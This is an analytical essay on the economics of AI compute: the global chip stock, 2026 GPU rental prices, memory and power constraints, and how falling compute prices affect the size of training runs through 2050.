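At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 20 million H100s, and the total was tripling every year. It can't keep tripling for long, because by about 2032 the chips would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. In 2026 demand exceeded supply, and the rent for a B200 roughly tripled. Higher prices for parts account for only a small share of that rise.

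### How much AI compute exists

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It works from company accounts and analysts' estimates because few firms publish how many chips they sell. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported over 15 million in January 2026. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the last quarter of 2025. Most of the gap would disappear if the lower figure were one quarter out of date, since a stock that triples in a year grows by about a third each quarter.

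The estimates of growth agree better. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Cuofano's figures for 2024 and 2025 imply 3.4-fold. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock can't keep growing at a faster rate than yearly installations do, so its growth should already be slowing a little.

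At 40% utilisation, the world's 21.3 million H100-equivalents perform about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, which would take 40 years on 2 million H100s, would take almost four years on all of them.

No single developer could obtain them all. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total, up from 386,000 a year earlier.

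Forecasts for the next few years assume slower growth than in 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written that year, expected the stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Each year, performance per chip would increase 1.35-fold and the number of chips 1.65-fold. At the same overall growth rate, starting from Cuofano's figure, the stock would reach 108 million by the end of 2027.

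JPMorgan's estimates of chip shipments show the same trend. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, gives them as 10.1 million in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, which is growth of 61% in 2026 and 43% in 2027.

### Wafers, lithography machines, memory and packaging

Making 23.3 million chips would take only about 1.2 million wafers a year if every chip had two large dies, as the B200 does, and each wafer gave 38 good dies. Two of the $25 billion factories in the earlier example could make that many wafers. The true number is probably lower, because many AI chips are smaller than a B200.

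AI firms can also take wafers from other buyers. In 2025 the four largest American designers used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers, so they could outbid the makers of phones and laptops for more. This works for a few years at most, after which the industry needs new factories. A leading-edge factory usually takes three years or more to build, equip and bring up to good yields. Sims reports in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that TSMC and its equipment suppliers were already struggling to meet demand in 2026.

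Lithography machines are a more distant limit. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, 1.2 million wafers a year need 24 million exposures. A machine running nonstop at 175 wafers an hour makes 1.5 million exposures a year, so 16 machines would be enough, or 32 if they ran half the time. ASML has lately sold more than that every year. But ten times as many wafers would require 160 to 320 machines, which is several years of ASML's output, and other chipmakers want the machines too.

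High-bandwidth memory is in much shorter supply. AI chips already use most of it, so their makers can't get much more by outbidding other buyers. At 192 gigabytes per chip, the 2027 shipments would need about 4.5 billion gigabytes. The main designers bought roughly 2 billion in 2025, judging by their component spending and a price of $15 a gigabyte, so supply would have to double in two years. Memory makers can convert lines that make ordinary DRAM, but that leaves less memory for everyone else, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

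Sims reports that Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix have quintupled memory prices since 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* reports that Apple then raised the prices of several product lines, and that its chief executive blamed memory and storage costs. Experts Sims cites expect shortages until at least 2028. SK Hynix and the memory firm Adata expect a shortage of DRAM to last into the next decade, though flash storage might get cheaper in 2027. Both companies sell memory, so they benefit if customers expect a shortage and sign long contracts.

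Demand for packaging also comes almost entirely from AI, but packaging capacity is easier to expand. The connections in a package are far larger than transistors, so packaging lines need simpler machines than fabs and TSMC can add them sooner. If yields rose from 80% to 95%, the same lines would also produce 19% more chips.

### Power

The 15 million H100-equivalents in The Decoder's report need over 10 gigawatts of power. A research group at S&P Global Energy says data centres will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers that suppliers are likely to ship.

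S&P's estimate leaves little room for growth after 2027. Sixty gigawatts over four years is 15 gigawatts a year, or about 640 watts for each of the 23.3 million chips in JPMorgan's forecast, and an H100 alone uses 700 watts. The two forecasts don't cover quite the same chips, since JPMorgan also counts Google's, but S&P's figure still looks like a minimum.

A developer can build a data centre in a year or two, but connecting it to the grid can take much longer. Getting large transformers and gas turbines can also take longer, because their makers have long order backlogs. Local opposition adds to the delay. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) expects regulatory resistance to AI construction, an issue in the November elections, to raise costs. Chips could therefore arrive faster than data centres can get the power to run them, a risk raised in the Chinese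 market report *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (CFi.CN, 2026).

Electricity supply will also end the current rate of growth. If the stock of compute triples each year and energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, as it has for GPUs, the power that AI chips need grows 2.3-fold a year. Starting from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would take seven years to reach about 3,500 gigawatts, the average output of all the world's power stations today.

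Suppose that in 2050 AI could use a quarter as much electricity as the world generates today, and each operation took a twentieth of the electricity it takes now. AI chips could then perform about 3 × 10³² FLOP a year, roughly 1,200 times as many as at the end of 2025. Growth in the stock of compute would have to slow to an average of 33% a year to stay within that limit. If compute became 140 times cheaper, as in the earlier estimate that allowed for slow gains in efficiency, using all of it would cost about $2.4 trillion a year, so money might limit growth before electricity does.

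### The rise in rents

The rent for a B200 nearly quadrupled between March and December, according to an index by Ornn, a firm that tracks rental deals. CFi.CN and the venture investor Tunguz reported the index figures.

| Date in 2026 | B200 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Late April | $4.95 |
| Early September | $6.38 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

Rents for the H100 and B200 fell in the first quarter to a low point in March, about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) ("AI brings old Nvidia graphics cards back into service"). That implies the B200 rented for about $3 in January, so its rent roughly tripled over the year.

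Published figures for other chips disagree, even when they come from the same source. According to Asianet Newsable, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to show that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian article cites the same firm and data but gives 143%, 111% and 54%.

The Russian article may have confused two measures. Its lowest and highest figures, 9% and 143%, match the range Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents exceeded what they would have been if each chip had lost value steadily over six years. But a rise measured against a falling price should be larger than the plain rise. That is true for the H100 but not the H200, so the mix-up can't be the whole explanation.

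Prices differ even more between separate indexes. In the last week of November, the startup Liquid Compute put the B300 at $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A few days later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported $10.85.

Some of this comes from how each index works. The mid-October transaction figure of $2.74 for the H100 gives more weight to large rentals, while the advertised median of $3.53 comes from 36 listings, and EconoTimes warned against comparing the two directly. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that rejects implausibly large jumps, which protects it from bad data but could make it slow to reflect a real shock. The index includes a survey of contract prices only for the H100.

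Contract prices and hourly rents can also move in different directions. In early 2026, H100 contract prices rose while Ornn's hourly rents fell. SemiAnalysis says the industry had expected H100 rents to drop once Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, demand stayed strong in late 2025 as more people ran openly available models, and memory prices pushed rents up further in January.

### Why the cost of a chip doesn't explain its rent

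A B200 costs roughly $2.50 an hour to own and run. If the chip costs $35,000, the server and network bring that to $70,000, and the building adds $10,000, the total is $80,000. Spread over five years at 10% interest, this comes to about $2.40 an hour, and electricity adds 10 cents. The March rent of $2.31 was slightly below this cost, and the December rent was three and a half times as high.

Memory prices could explain only a little of the difference. If high-bandwidth memory also became five times as expensive, the memory in a B200 would cost $11,600 more, adding about 35 cents an hour. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because AI firms buy high-bandwidth memory on long contracts.

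TSMC's price rises matter even less. The 5% to 10% increases take effect in 2027, and MacRumors reports another 10% to 15% on orders that exceed the customer's forecast. If both applied in full, the logic dies in a B200 would cost about $240 more, which adds less than a cent an hour. MacRumors, citing Nikkei Asia, attributes the increases to the rising cost of materials, equipment and factories abroad.

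The rest of the rise went to the chips' owners. Nobody can add many GPUs within a few months, so when demand jumps, rents climb until enough customers decide not to rent. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 rents. This is only a correlation, and releases are frequent enough that some would coincide with jumps by chance.

Rents for different chips suggest that customers were competing more for memory than for arithmetic. The table uses EconoTimes' rents for 28 November and NVIDIA's specifications, and assumes 40% utilisation.

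| Chip | Memory (GB) | 16-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Rent per hour | Rent per 100 GB | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1 | $2.95 | $3.69 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200 | 141 | 1 | $6.88 | $4.88 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | 192 | 2.3 | $9.52 | $4.96 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300 | 288 | 2.3 | $10.85 | $3.77 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |

The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, yet it cost 2.3 times as much to rent. Rents per gigabyte of memory were within about a third of each other for all four chips. A chip that serves users has to hold the model and every open conversation in memory, so more memory lets it run larger models for more people.

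So newer chips cost more to rent per operation than H100s in late 2026, although newer chips usually cost less. A forecaster who tracked rents for the newest chips would have concluded that compute was getting more expensive.

### Signs of a surplus in November

Some of the pressure on rents eased at the end of the year. Parekh reports that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its asking price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5, below the market rate of $6.53. New US limits on Chinese firms' access to chips also left data centres in Asia with spare capacity, which they tried to sell to American customers.

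Rents on long contracts seem to have fallen further than hourly rents. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* ("Has the AI computing market turned?") quotes an executive who saw rents on multi-year contracts for some of the newest chips fall by 30–40% within weeks. Another buyer got up to 20% off the October average for leases of three to five years. Ornn's hourly rent for the B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

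If that difference is real, the cheap five-year leases suggest that people in the market expect plenty of supply later, because anyone who signs one is betting on rents over all five years. In April, some buyers had been so anxious about future capacity that they paid more than the current rate to secure it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But the evidence for the change comes from two people's accounts, and most deals in this market are private.

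H200 rents rose by 14.7% in the week to 28 November, but by early December the main indexes showed fairly stable rents. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* ("AI developers regret renting too much compute and start reselling it") suggests that the problem may have been how chips were distributed, since some startups had rented more than they needed. It adds that the indexes draw mostly on small cloud companies, although a few very large ones dominate the market.

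### Do shortages end in gluts?

High rents attract investment quickly. At $8.92 an hour, a B200 that is always rented out earns back its $80,000 cost in about a year, though CFi.CN's figure is nine months. At the March rent it would have taken more than four years. Many firms respond by ordering chips at the same time, but chips take months to arrive and factories take years to build. By then demand may have changed, and owners who have already paid for their chips will rent them out at any price above running costs.

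H100 rents have already been through one such cycle. They were around $8 an hour in early 2024, when NVIDIA could not make enough H100s, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. They then fell faster than rents for earlier chips had, reached their lowest point in 2025, and began rising again that December, according to Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP*. The wider chip industry has similar cycles. The chip shortage of 2021 was followed by a glut of memory by 2023, when memory makers lost money and cut production.

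Ko reports that the chief executive of Crusoe, a data centre company, said in October that H100s were renting for more than when they first shipped in 2023. That may be true of Crusoe's own contracts, but the index, at under $3, was still far below the 2024 peak.

This shortage may last longer. Tunguz (2026) cites Bank of America's projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029, and Nebius, another firm that rents out GPUs, told CNBC that it expects to sell all its 2027 capacity. Several inputs are scarce at once, so a new memory factory doesn't help a developer who is waiting for a grid connection. Financing also limits construction. Lenders have mostly insisted that a large cloud company guarantee the rent, and SemiAnalysis warns that once those companies have guaranteed all they can, lending for new projects could stop. To help cover the shortfall, NVIDIA has promised up to $118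 billion in guarantees, according to CFi.CN.

The argument that demand will keep absorbing whatever gets built looks weaker than it did in the spring. Phillips reports that people used much more AI in 2026, but that spending grew much more slowly because competition cut the price of using models. Spending growth slowed most among the heaviest business users. Companies that rent chips to run AI services can't keep paying more for each chip for long while charging less for what it produces, as they were doing in 2026.

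A surplus of chips at some point before 2030 seems more likely than not. Chips might sit unused in warehouses while data centres with power remain scarce. In that case chip prices would fall, but the rent for a working GPU could stay high.

The main danger in forecasting to 2050 is starting from a price distorted by a shortage. Renting a B200 gave about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in March 2026 but only 3.6 × 10¹⁷ in December. If the cost of compute halves every 2.5 years, a forecast starting from the December price would put every later milestone about five years later than one starting from the March price. The cost of owning the hardware is a steadier starting point. But a developer who needs compute in a particular year has to pay that year's price, and a shortage like this one in 2050 could make that price several times higher than even a perfect forecast of the trend.

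## Does cheaper compute lead to larger training runs?

Cheaper compute makes larger training runs possible, but it accounts for only about a quarter of their growth since 2020. The rest came from developers spending more. Spending can't keep growing that fast for long, so the price of compute will probably matter much more in the 2030s and 2040s than it does now.

### Where the growth since 2020 came from

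The compute in a training run is the product of two numbers:

**compute in a run = spending × FLOP per dollar**

The growth rates of spending and FLOP per dollar multiply to give the growth rate of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply that FLOP per dollar grew about 1.43-fold, or 43%, a year, close to the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips since 2023.

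The compute used in frontier runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At these rates, spending rose roughly 1,300-fold and FLOP per dollar roughly 8-fold. If spending had stayed at its 2020 level, frontier runs would now be only about 8 times as large as they were then.

The split was similar before 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Their training compute grew about 5-fold a year, while GPU price-performance grew only about 32% a year.

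The split doesn't show how much developers would have spent if prices had stayed the same. They might have spent less, because the same money would have bought a weaker model, or they might have spent more to make up the difference.

### How buyers respond to a lower price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the price halves, the quantity is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. Total spending then rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

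For a training run, the elasticity depends on how much more a larger run earns. A developer maximizes profit by adding compute until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar of revenue. Suppose revenue is A√C, where C is the amount of compute and A is a constant. The next unit of compute then adds A/(2√C) in revenue. Setting this equal to the price per unit, p, gives C = A²/(4p²), so halving the price quadruples the most profitable size for the run, which is an elasticity of 2.

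The table shows this case and two with lower elasticities. The last two columns are for a run that costs $500 million today, after the price of compute falls 100-fold, which is within the 84- to 170-fold range calculated earlier for 2050.

| Elasticity | How revenue grows with compute | Compute if the price halves | Compute if it falls 100-fold | Cost of the run after a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
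| 0.5 | Each doubling halves the gap to a ceiling | 1.4 times | 10 times | $50 million |
| 1 | Each doubling adds the same amount | 2 times | 100 times | $500 million |
| 2 | Each quadrupling doubles revenue | 4 times | 10,000 times | $50 billion |

The same fall in price could therefore make training runs 10 or 10,000 times larger. Even an accurate price forecast doesn't help much in predicting their size without a rough estimate of the elasticity.

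Past growth is a poor guide to the price elasticity of demand for compute. If falling prices had caused all the growth in training compute since 2020, the elasticity would have to be about 4.5. The combined computing power of AI chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the same calculation for those sales gives about 2.3. Both figures are too high to be believable, because buyers also wanted more compute at any given price as AI models became more useful. In 2026 the amount of compute in use kept growing even though rents rose sharply, so the same method would wrongly suggest that higher prices increase demand.

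There is better evidence that total spending rises as AI gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than costs fall, and calls this a case of Jevons paradox, in which total spending on something rises after it becomes cheaper. But Axios notes that some investment goes to power contracts and buildings for later years, so spending is an imperfect measure of demand for compute today.

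Prices for using AI models show the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running three sets of test questions on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered.

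Gundlach and colleagues had data on prices but not on how much people bought, so their results don't give an elasticity. They also attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms, much more than they attribute to cheaper hardware.

Demand for training models may not behave like demand for using them, either. Millions of customers decide separately whether an answer is worth a few cents, while only a few companies decide whether to pay for a very large training run, and they must guess what it will earn. A slightly better model may win most of a rival's customers, which would make a large run worth far more to the company that trains it than to the industry as a whole.

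### Two forecasts of spending

Cotra's spending forecast was far above the superforecasters' from the start. She expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, with spending doubling every two years at first and more slowly later, up to her cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. She based the growth rate on estimates of how much companies would pay for a whole project to build transformative AI and what share of that would go to the final run.

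The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Their forecasts imply that spending will double every 8.4 years from then until 2050. According to Hadshar, many of them estimated the current cost and then applied a modest multiplier.

Epoch AI's 2023 report on training costs made a third forecast, which also used Cotra's cap as a milestone. In this forecast, spending starts at $380 million in 2025 and grows about 1.6-fold a year.

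| Forecast | Starting cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $1 billion in 2025 | cap of about $550 billion in 2050, if the US economy grows 3% a year |
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million in 2024 | $300 million in 2050 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | over $233 billion, or 1% of US output in 2021, by 2040 |

The most expensive training run in 2025 probably cost between $400 million and $500 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which cost about $40 million. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes to $500 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

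Cotra's figure was about twice the true cost, the superforecasters' was about a tenth of it, and Epoch AI's starting figure was the closest of the three. By 2025, the largest run had probably already passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2050. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament, but didn't release it until 2023.

Cotra's forecast may have been more accurate than it looks. She thought the most expensive run would probably be one its developer never released, and that it might cost two to eight times as much as the most expensive public one. Nobody outside the companies can check this. But in 2022 she became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

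It's unclear how fast the cost of the largest runs is growing now. A tenfold rise between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026 is about a doubling each year, much less than the 3.5-fold trend. Growth may have slowed, but developers publish less than they used to, so the data may be missing the most expensive recent runs.

### When it pays to wait

Falling prices can also delay the start of a training run. Suppose a run would take ten years on the hardware a developer can afford today, and price-performance improves by 49% a year. If the developer waits three and a half years, the same money buys hardware four times as fast. The run then takes two and a half years and finishes six years from now instead of ten.

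The same reasoning gives a best length for any run. Suppose a developer wants as much compute as possible by a fixed date, has a fixed budget for hardware, and keeps the same hardware for the whole run. A run of length L must start L years before that date, when each dollar bought less speed. If hardware improves at a continuous rate g, then:

**compute by the date ∝ L × e^(−gL)**

Starting a run of length L slightly earlier increases its computing time at a proportional rate of 1/L, but lowers its hardware's speed at a rate of g, the continuous rate at which hardware improves. The two effects balance when L = 1/g, which is the best length. If hardware improves by 49% a year, g is ln 1.49, or about 0.4, so the best length is about 2.5 years. A run half as long still gets 82% as much compute, and one twice as long gets 74%.

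Growing budgets shorten the best length for a training run, because a developer who waits can buy more chips as well as better ones. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the limits to scaling, estimates that better chips and higher spending have made the largest training systems 3.55 times faster each year. That is a continuous growth rate of 1.27 a year, which gives a best length of about nine and a half months. Epoch AI likewise finds that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

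Better algorithms further shorten the best length for a training run if a developer can't adopt them partway through. If they triple the value of each operation every year, they add 1.1 to the rate, and the best length falls to five months. Real runs are less rigid because developers can add chips or change their methods during training.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Training time for frontier models has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend runs would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute of 5-fold a year would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips to make up for it.

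The limit on the length of training runs would loosen if progress slowed. If budgets stayed flat, hardware improved 1.4-fold a year and algorithms did not improve, the best length would be three years. If algorithms also kept tripling the value of each operation every year, the best length would be only about eight months. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training time would keep growing until about 2031 if three-year runs were allowed. But a company that trains for three years may lose its customers to a rival with a newer model.

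### Investment in the GATE model

Spending on compute also affects its price. *GATE* models both this effect and the effect of price on spending. A planner in the model divides the economy's output among consumption, compute, other capital, and research on hardware and software to maximize the present value of all future consumption.

Research raises the efficiency of hardware according to this formula:

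**yearly growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ**

Here H is the compute per year that a dollar of hardware provides, R is spending on hardware research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. If φ is positive, each improvement is harder to achieve than the last, so progress slows when research spending is constant. Better hardware helps only with new purchases, whereas better software makes every existing chip more useful.

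Spending can also raise prices. In GATE, each extra unit of compute costs more when the whole economy buys compute faster, because factories and suppliers can't expand instantly. Doubling investment in a year therefore buys less than twice as much compute.

Even with this penalty, the model's best plan is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls that result dubious, although Epoch AI built the model. The planner in the basic version knows what the investment will earn. Real investors lack that knowledge, so they are more likely to increase spending in steps and check the returns after each one. GATE has an optional setting for uncertainty, which should make investment more gradual.

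Each increase in scale also takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a few hundred GPUs in days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On recent trends, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

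### When spending levels off

If spending on training stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as the price of compute falls. *Slowdown After 2028* examines this possibility. The largest training systems of 2024 cost $4–5 billion, including chips, buildings and networks, and OpenAI's system in Abilene, Texas, was due to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which is barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which is plausible only if AI has become enormously profitable by then.

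If spending levels off at $140 billion, the speed of the largest systems will go from growing 3.55-fold a year to growing 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which price-performance improves. Their speed would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter on the essay expected growth to slow less, to about 1.56-fold a year, with chip production growing 1.3-fold and chip performance 1.2-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 22. The disagreement was partly about NVIDIA's margin, which might shrink once spending stops growing. The reply was that removing the margin would save less than three years.

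The slowdown could also be worse than the essay suggests. Earlier sections estimated halving times of 3.4 to 3.9 years from better chips and cheaper manufacturing, or growth of only 20–23% a year. At those rates, systems would become 50 to 90 times faster between 2028 and 2050, and a 2,000-fold increase would take about 40 years. Flat spending on chips might also keep spending on chip research flat, which slows progress further in GATE's formula if φ is positive.

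Training text may also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use about 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) if only a small part of the model is active for each token. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, but a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. If more compute can't produce a much better model without more data, demand for training compute will be less elastic. Developers could still use the compute to train models on video or by trial and error.

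The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show spending levelling off. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. But it also reports that five big cloud companies' investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by that quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

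Developers have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which can't continue forever. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry's investment more than doubled every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027.

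An AI company could also make its final training run several times larger without a bigger budget by diverting compute from other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about $500 million, or 10%, of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final runs for the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. However, a company that diverted this compute would have to give up experiments that show how to train the model well.

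Cotra's cap on spending, 1% of US output, looks very high compared with these limits. If a $140 billion system lasts five years, a training run of three and a half months uses up about $8 billion of its value, roughly a thirtieth of the cap based on 2021 output. To spend the full 1% on a one-year run, a developer would need more than a trillion dollars' worth of hardware.

The next table shows how much this matters by 2050. It assumes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, about 100 times what a large buyer got in late 2025.

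| Spending on the largest run in 2050 | Compute in the run |
|---|---|
| $300 million (superforecasters) | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| $8 billion (systems level off at $140 billion) | 2.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| $550 billion (Cotra's cap) | 1.7 × 10³² FLOP |

By the earlier estimate, the largest of these runs would need more than half of the AI compute that a quarter of today's electricity could power for a year in 2050, so it may be impossible at any price. The $8 billion figure seems the most realistic of the three, though it could easily be several times too low if AI earns enough to justify larger systems or longer runs.

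Higher spending caused most of the growth in training compute after 2020, but if spending does level off, cheaper hardware will cause most of it. With the budget for a run growing 3% a year along with the economy, and FLOP per dollar growing about 20%, cheaper hardware would account for over four fifths of the growth. If hardware prices then fell more slowly than forecast, large runs would be delayed by years, whereas in the 2020s higher spending could easily make up the difference.

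### Training models or running them

Developers may use cheaper compute to run models for users instead of training new ones. A developer pays to train a model once, but pays to run it every time someone uses it. As use grows, running the model leaves less hardware for training unless the developer buys enough for both.

Hardware has lately improved faster for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, than its raw speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure what the chips could do, so they don't show how much compute developers moved away from training.

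More compute at the time of use can also replace some training. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and pick the best answer. GATE assumes that 10 to 100 times more compute per task has about the same effect as 10 times more training. A developer with a fixed training budget can therefore make a model more capable on the few tasks that are worth the extra expense. But extra reasoning can't make up for a model that is much too weak.

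Heavy use of a model is a reason to train it more. A model with more training can do the same task with less compute, and this saving applies every time someone uses it. Under GATE's assumption about this trade-off, the cheapest way to reach a given level of capability is to spend one to two dollars on training for every dollar spent on running the model. If use grew 100-fold and the developer wanted the same capability, the training run that minimizes total cost would be 5 to 10 times larger.

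That calculation assumes the model stays in use long enough to repay the cost of training it, so it often makes training look more worthwhile than it is. A model that is replaced by a better one after six months has little time to repay that cost. During a shortage, a developer also has to choose between using compute to serve customers who will pay now and using it to train a larger model that may earn more later. Some of the compute that becomes affordable by 2050 will therefore go to running models, even if developers want to train much larger ones, and a forecast that assigns all of it to training will overestimate the size of training runs.

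## How likely are cost reductions to fail or come late?

Compute will probably keep getting cheaper until 2050, but the thousandfold fall that Cotra forecast is more likely to come a decade late than on time. A forecast like hers can fail in three ways:

- Progress stops early. If the cost halves every 2.5 years until about 2033 and then stays flat, compute ends up only ten times cheaper.
- Progress continues too slowly. If compute becomes 100 times cheaper by 2050 and the pace then holds, the thousandfold fall arrives around 2063.
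- Costs fall as forecast, but buyers don't benefit, because sellers keep the saving or a shortage pushes prices up.

### Research is getting harder

Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from a simple equation:

**growth rate of chip density = research productivity × number of researchers**

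"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. By this estimate, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 7% a year, while chip density kept growing by about 35% a year. Each researcher was therefore an eighteenth as productive by the end. If sustaining the same growth in density keeps requiring 7% more research effort each year, that effort would have to grow about fivefold again by 2050.

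Research productivity still appears to have fallen when Intel is left out. Nintil, a blog about science and technology, points out that Intel dominates the spending data, which also include firms such as Broadcom that don't compete to make the densest chips. Intel may just have become less efficient, since its research spending rose 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015 and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much faster. But when Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, research effort still rose about 8-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 11% a year. This makes the decline in productivity steeper than in the original estimate.

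Another objection is to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that after 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds far more transistors than the early ones did, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people. This is fair, but a cost forecaster needs to know whether the same percentage improvement will continue.

Two newer studies of American firms dispute the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research, but that the growth not explained by patents declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that new technology made rivals'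 technology obsolete sooner.

The two results suggest that some of the extra chip researchers may be trying to outdo each other rather than dealing with harder physics. They don't overturn the finding on Moore's law, which is based on chip density rather than patents or profits.

The data may not show that research effort drives progress at all. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) argue that a good measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than assuming effort has no effect, but they find that often no available measure does. *Below the Surface* (2026) adds that physical limits and rising research costs both affect Moore's law, and that their effects are hard to separate.

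Even so, recent evidence points to a further decline in research productivity. imec's roadmap implies that density will grow by about 9% a year until 2038, instead of 35%. At that rate, research productivity will fall to less than a third of what Bloom and colleagues measured, unless the industry cuts its research.

### War, export controls and limits on compute

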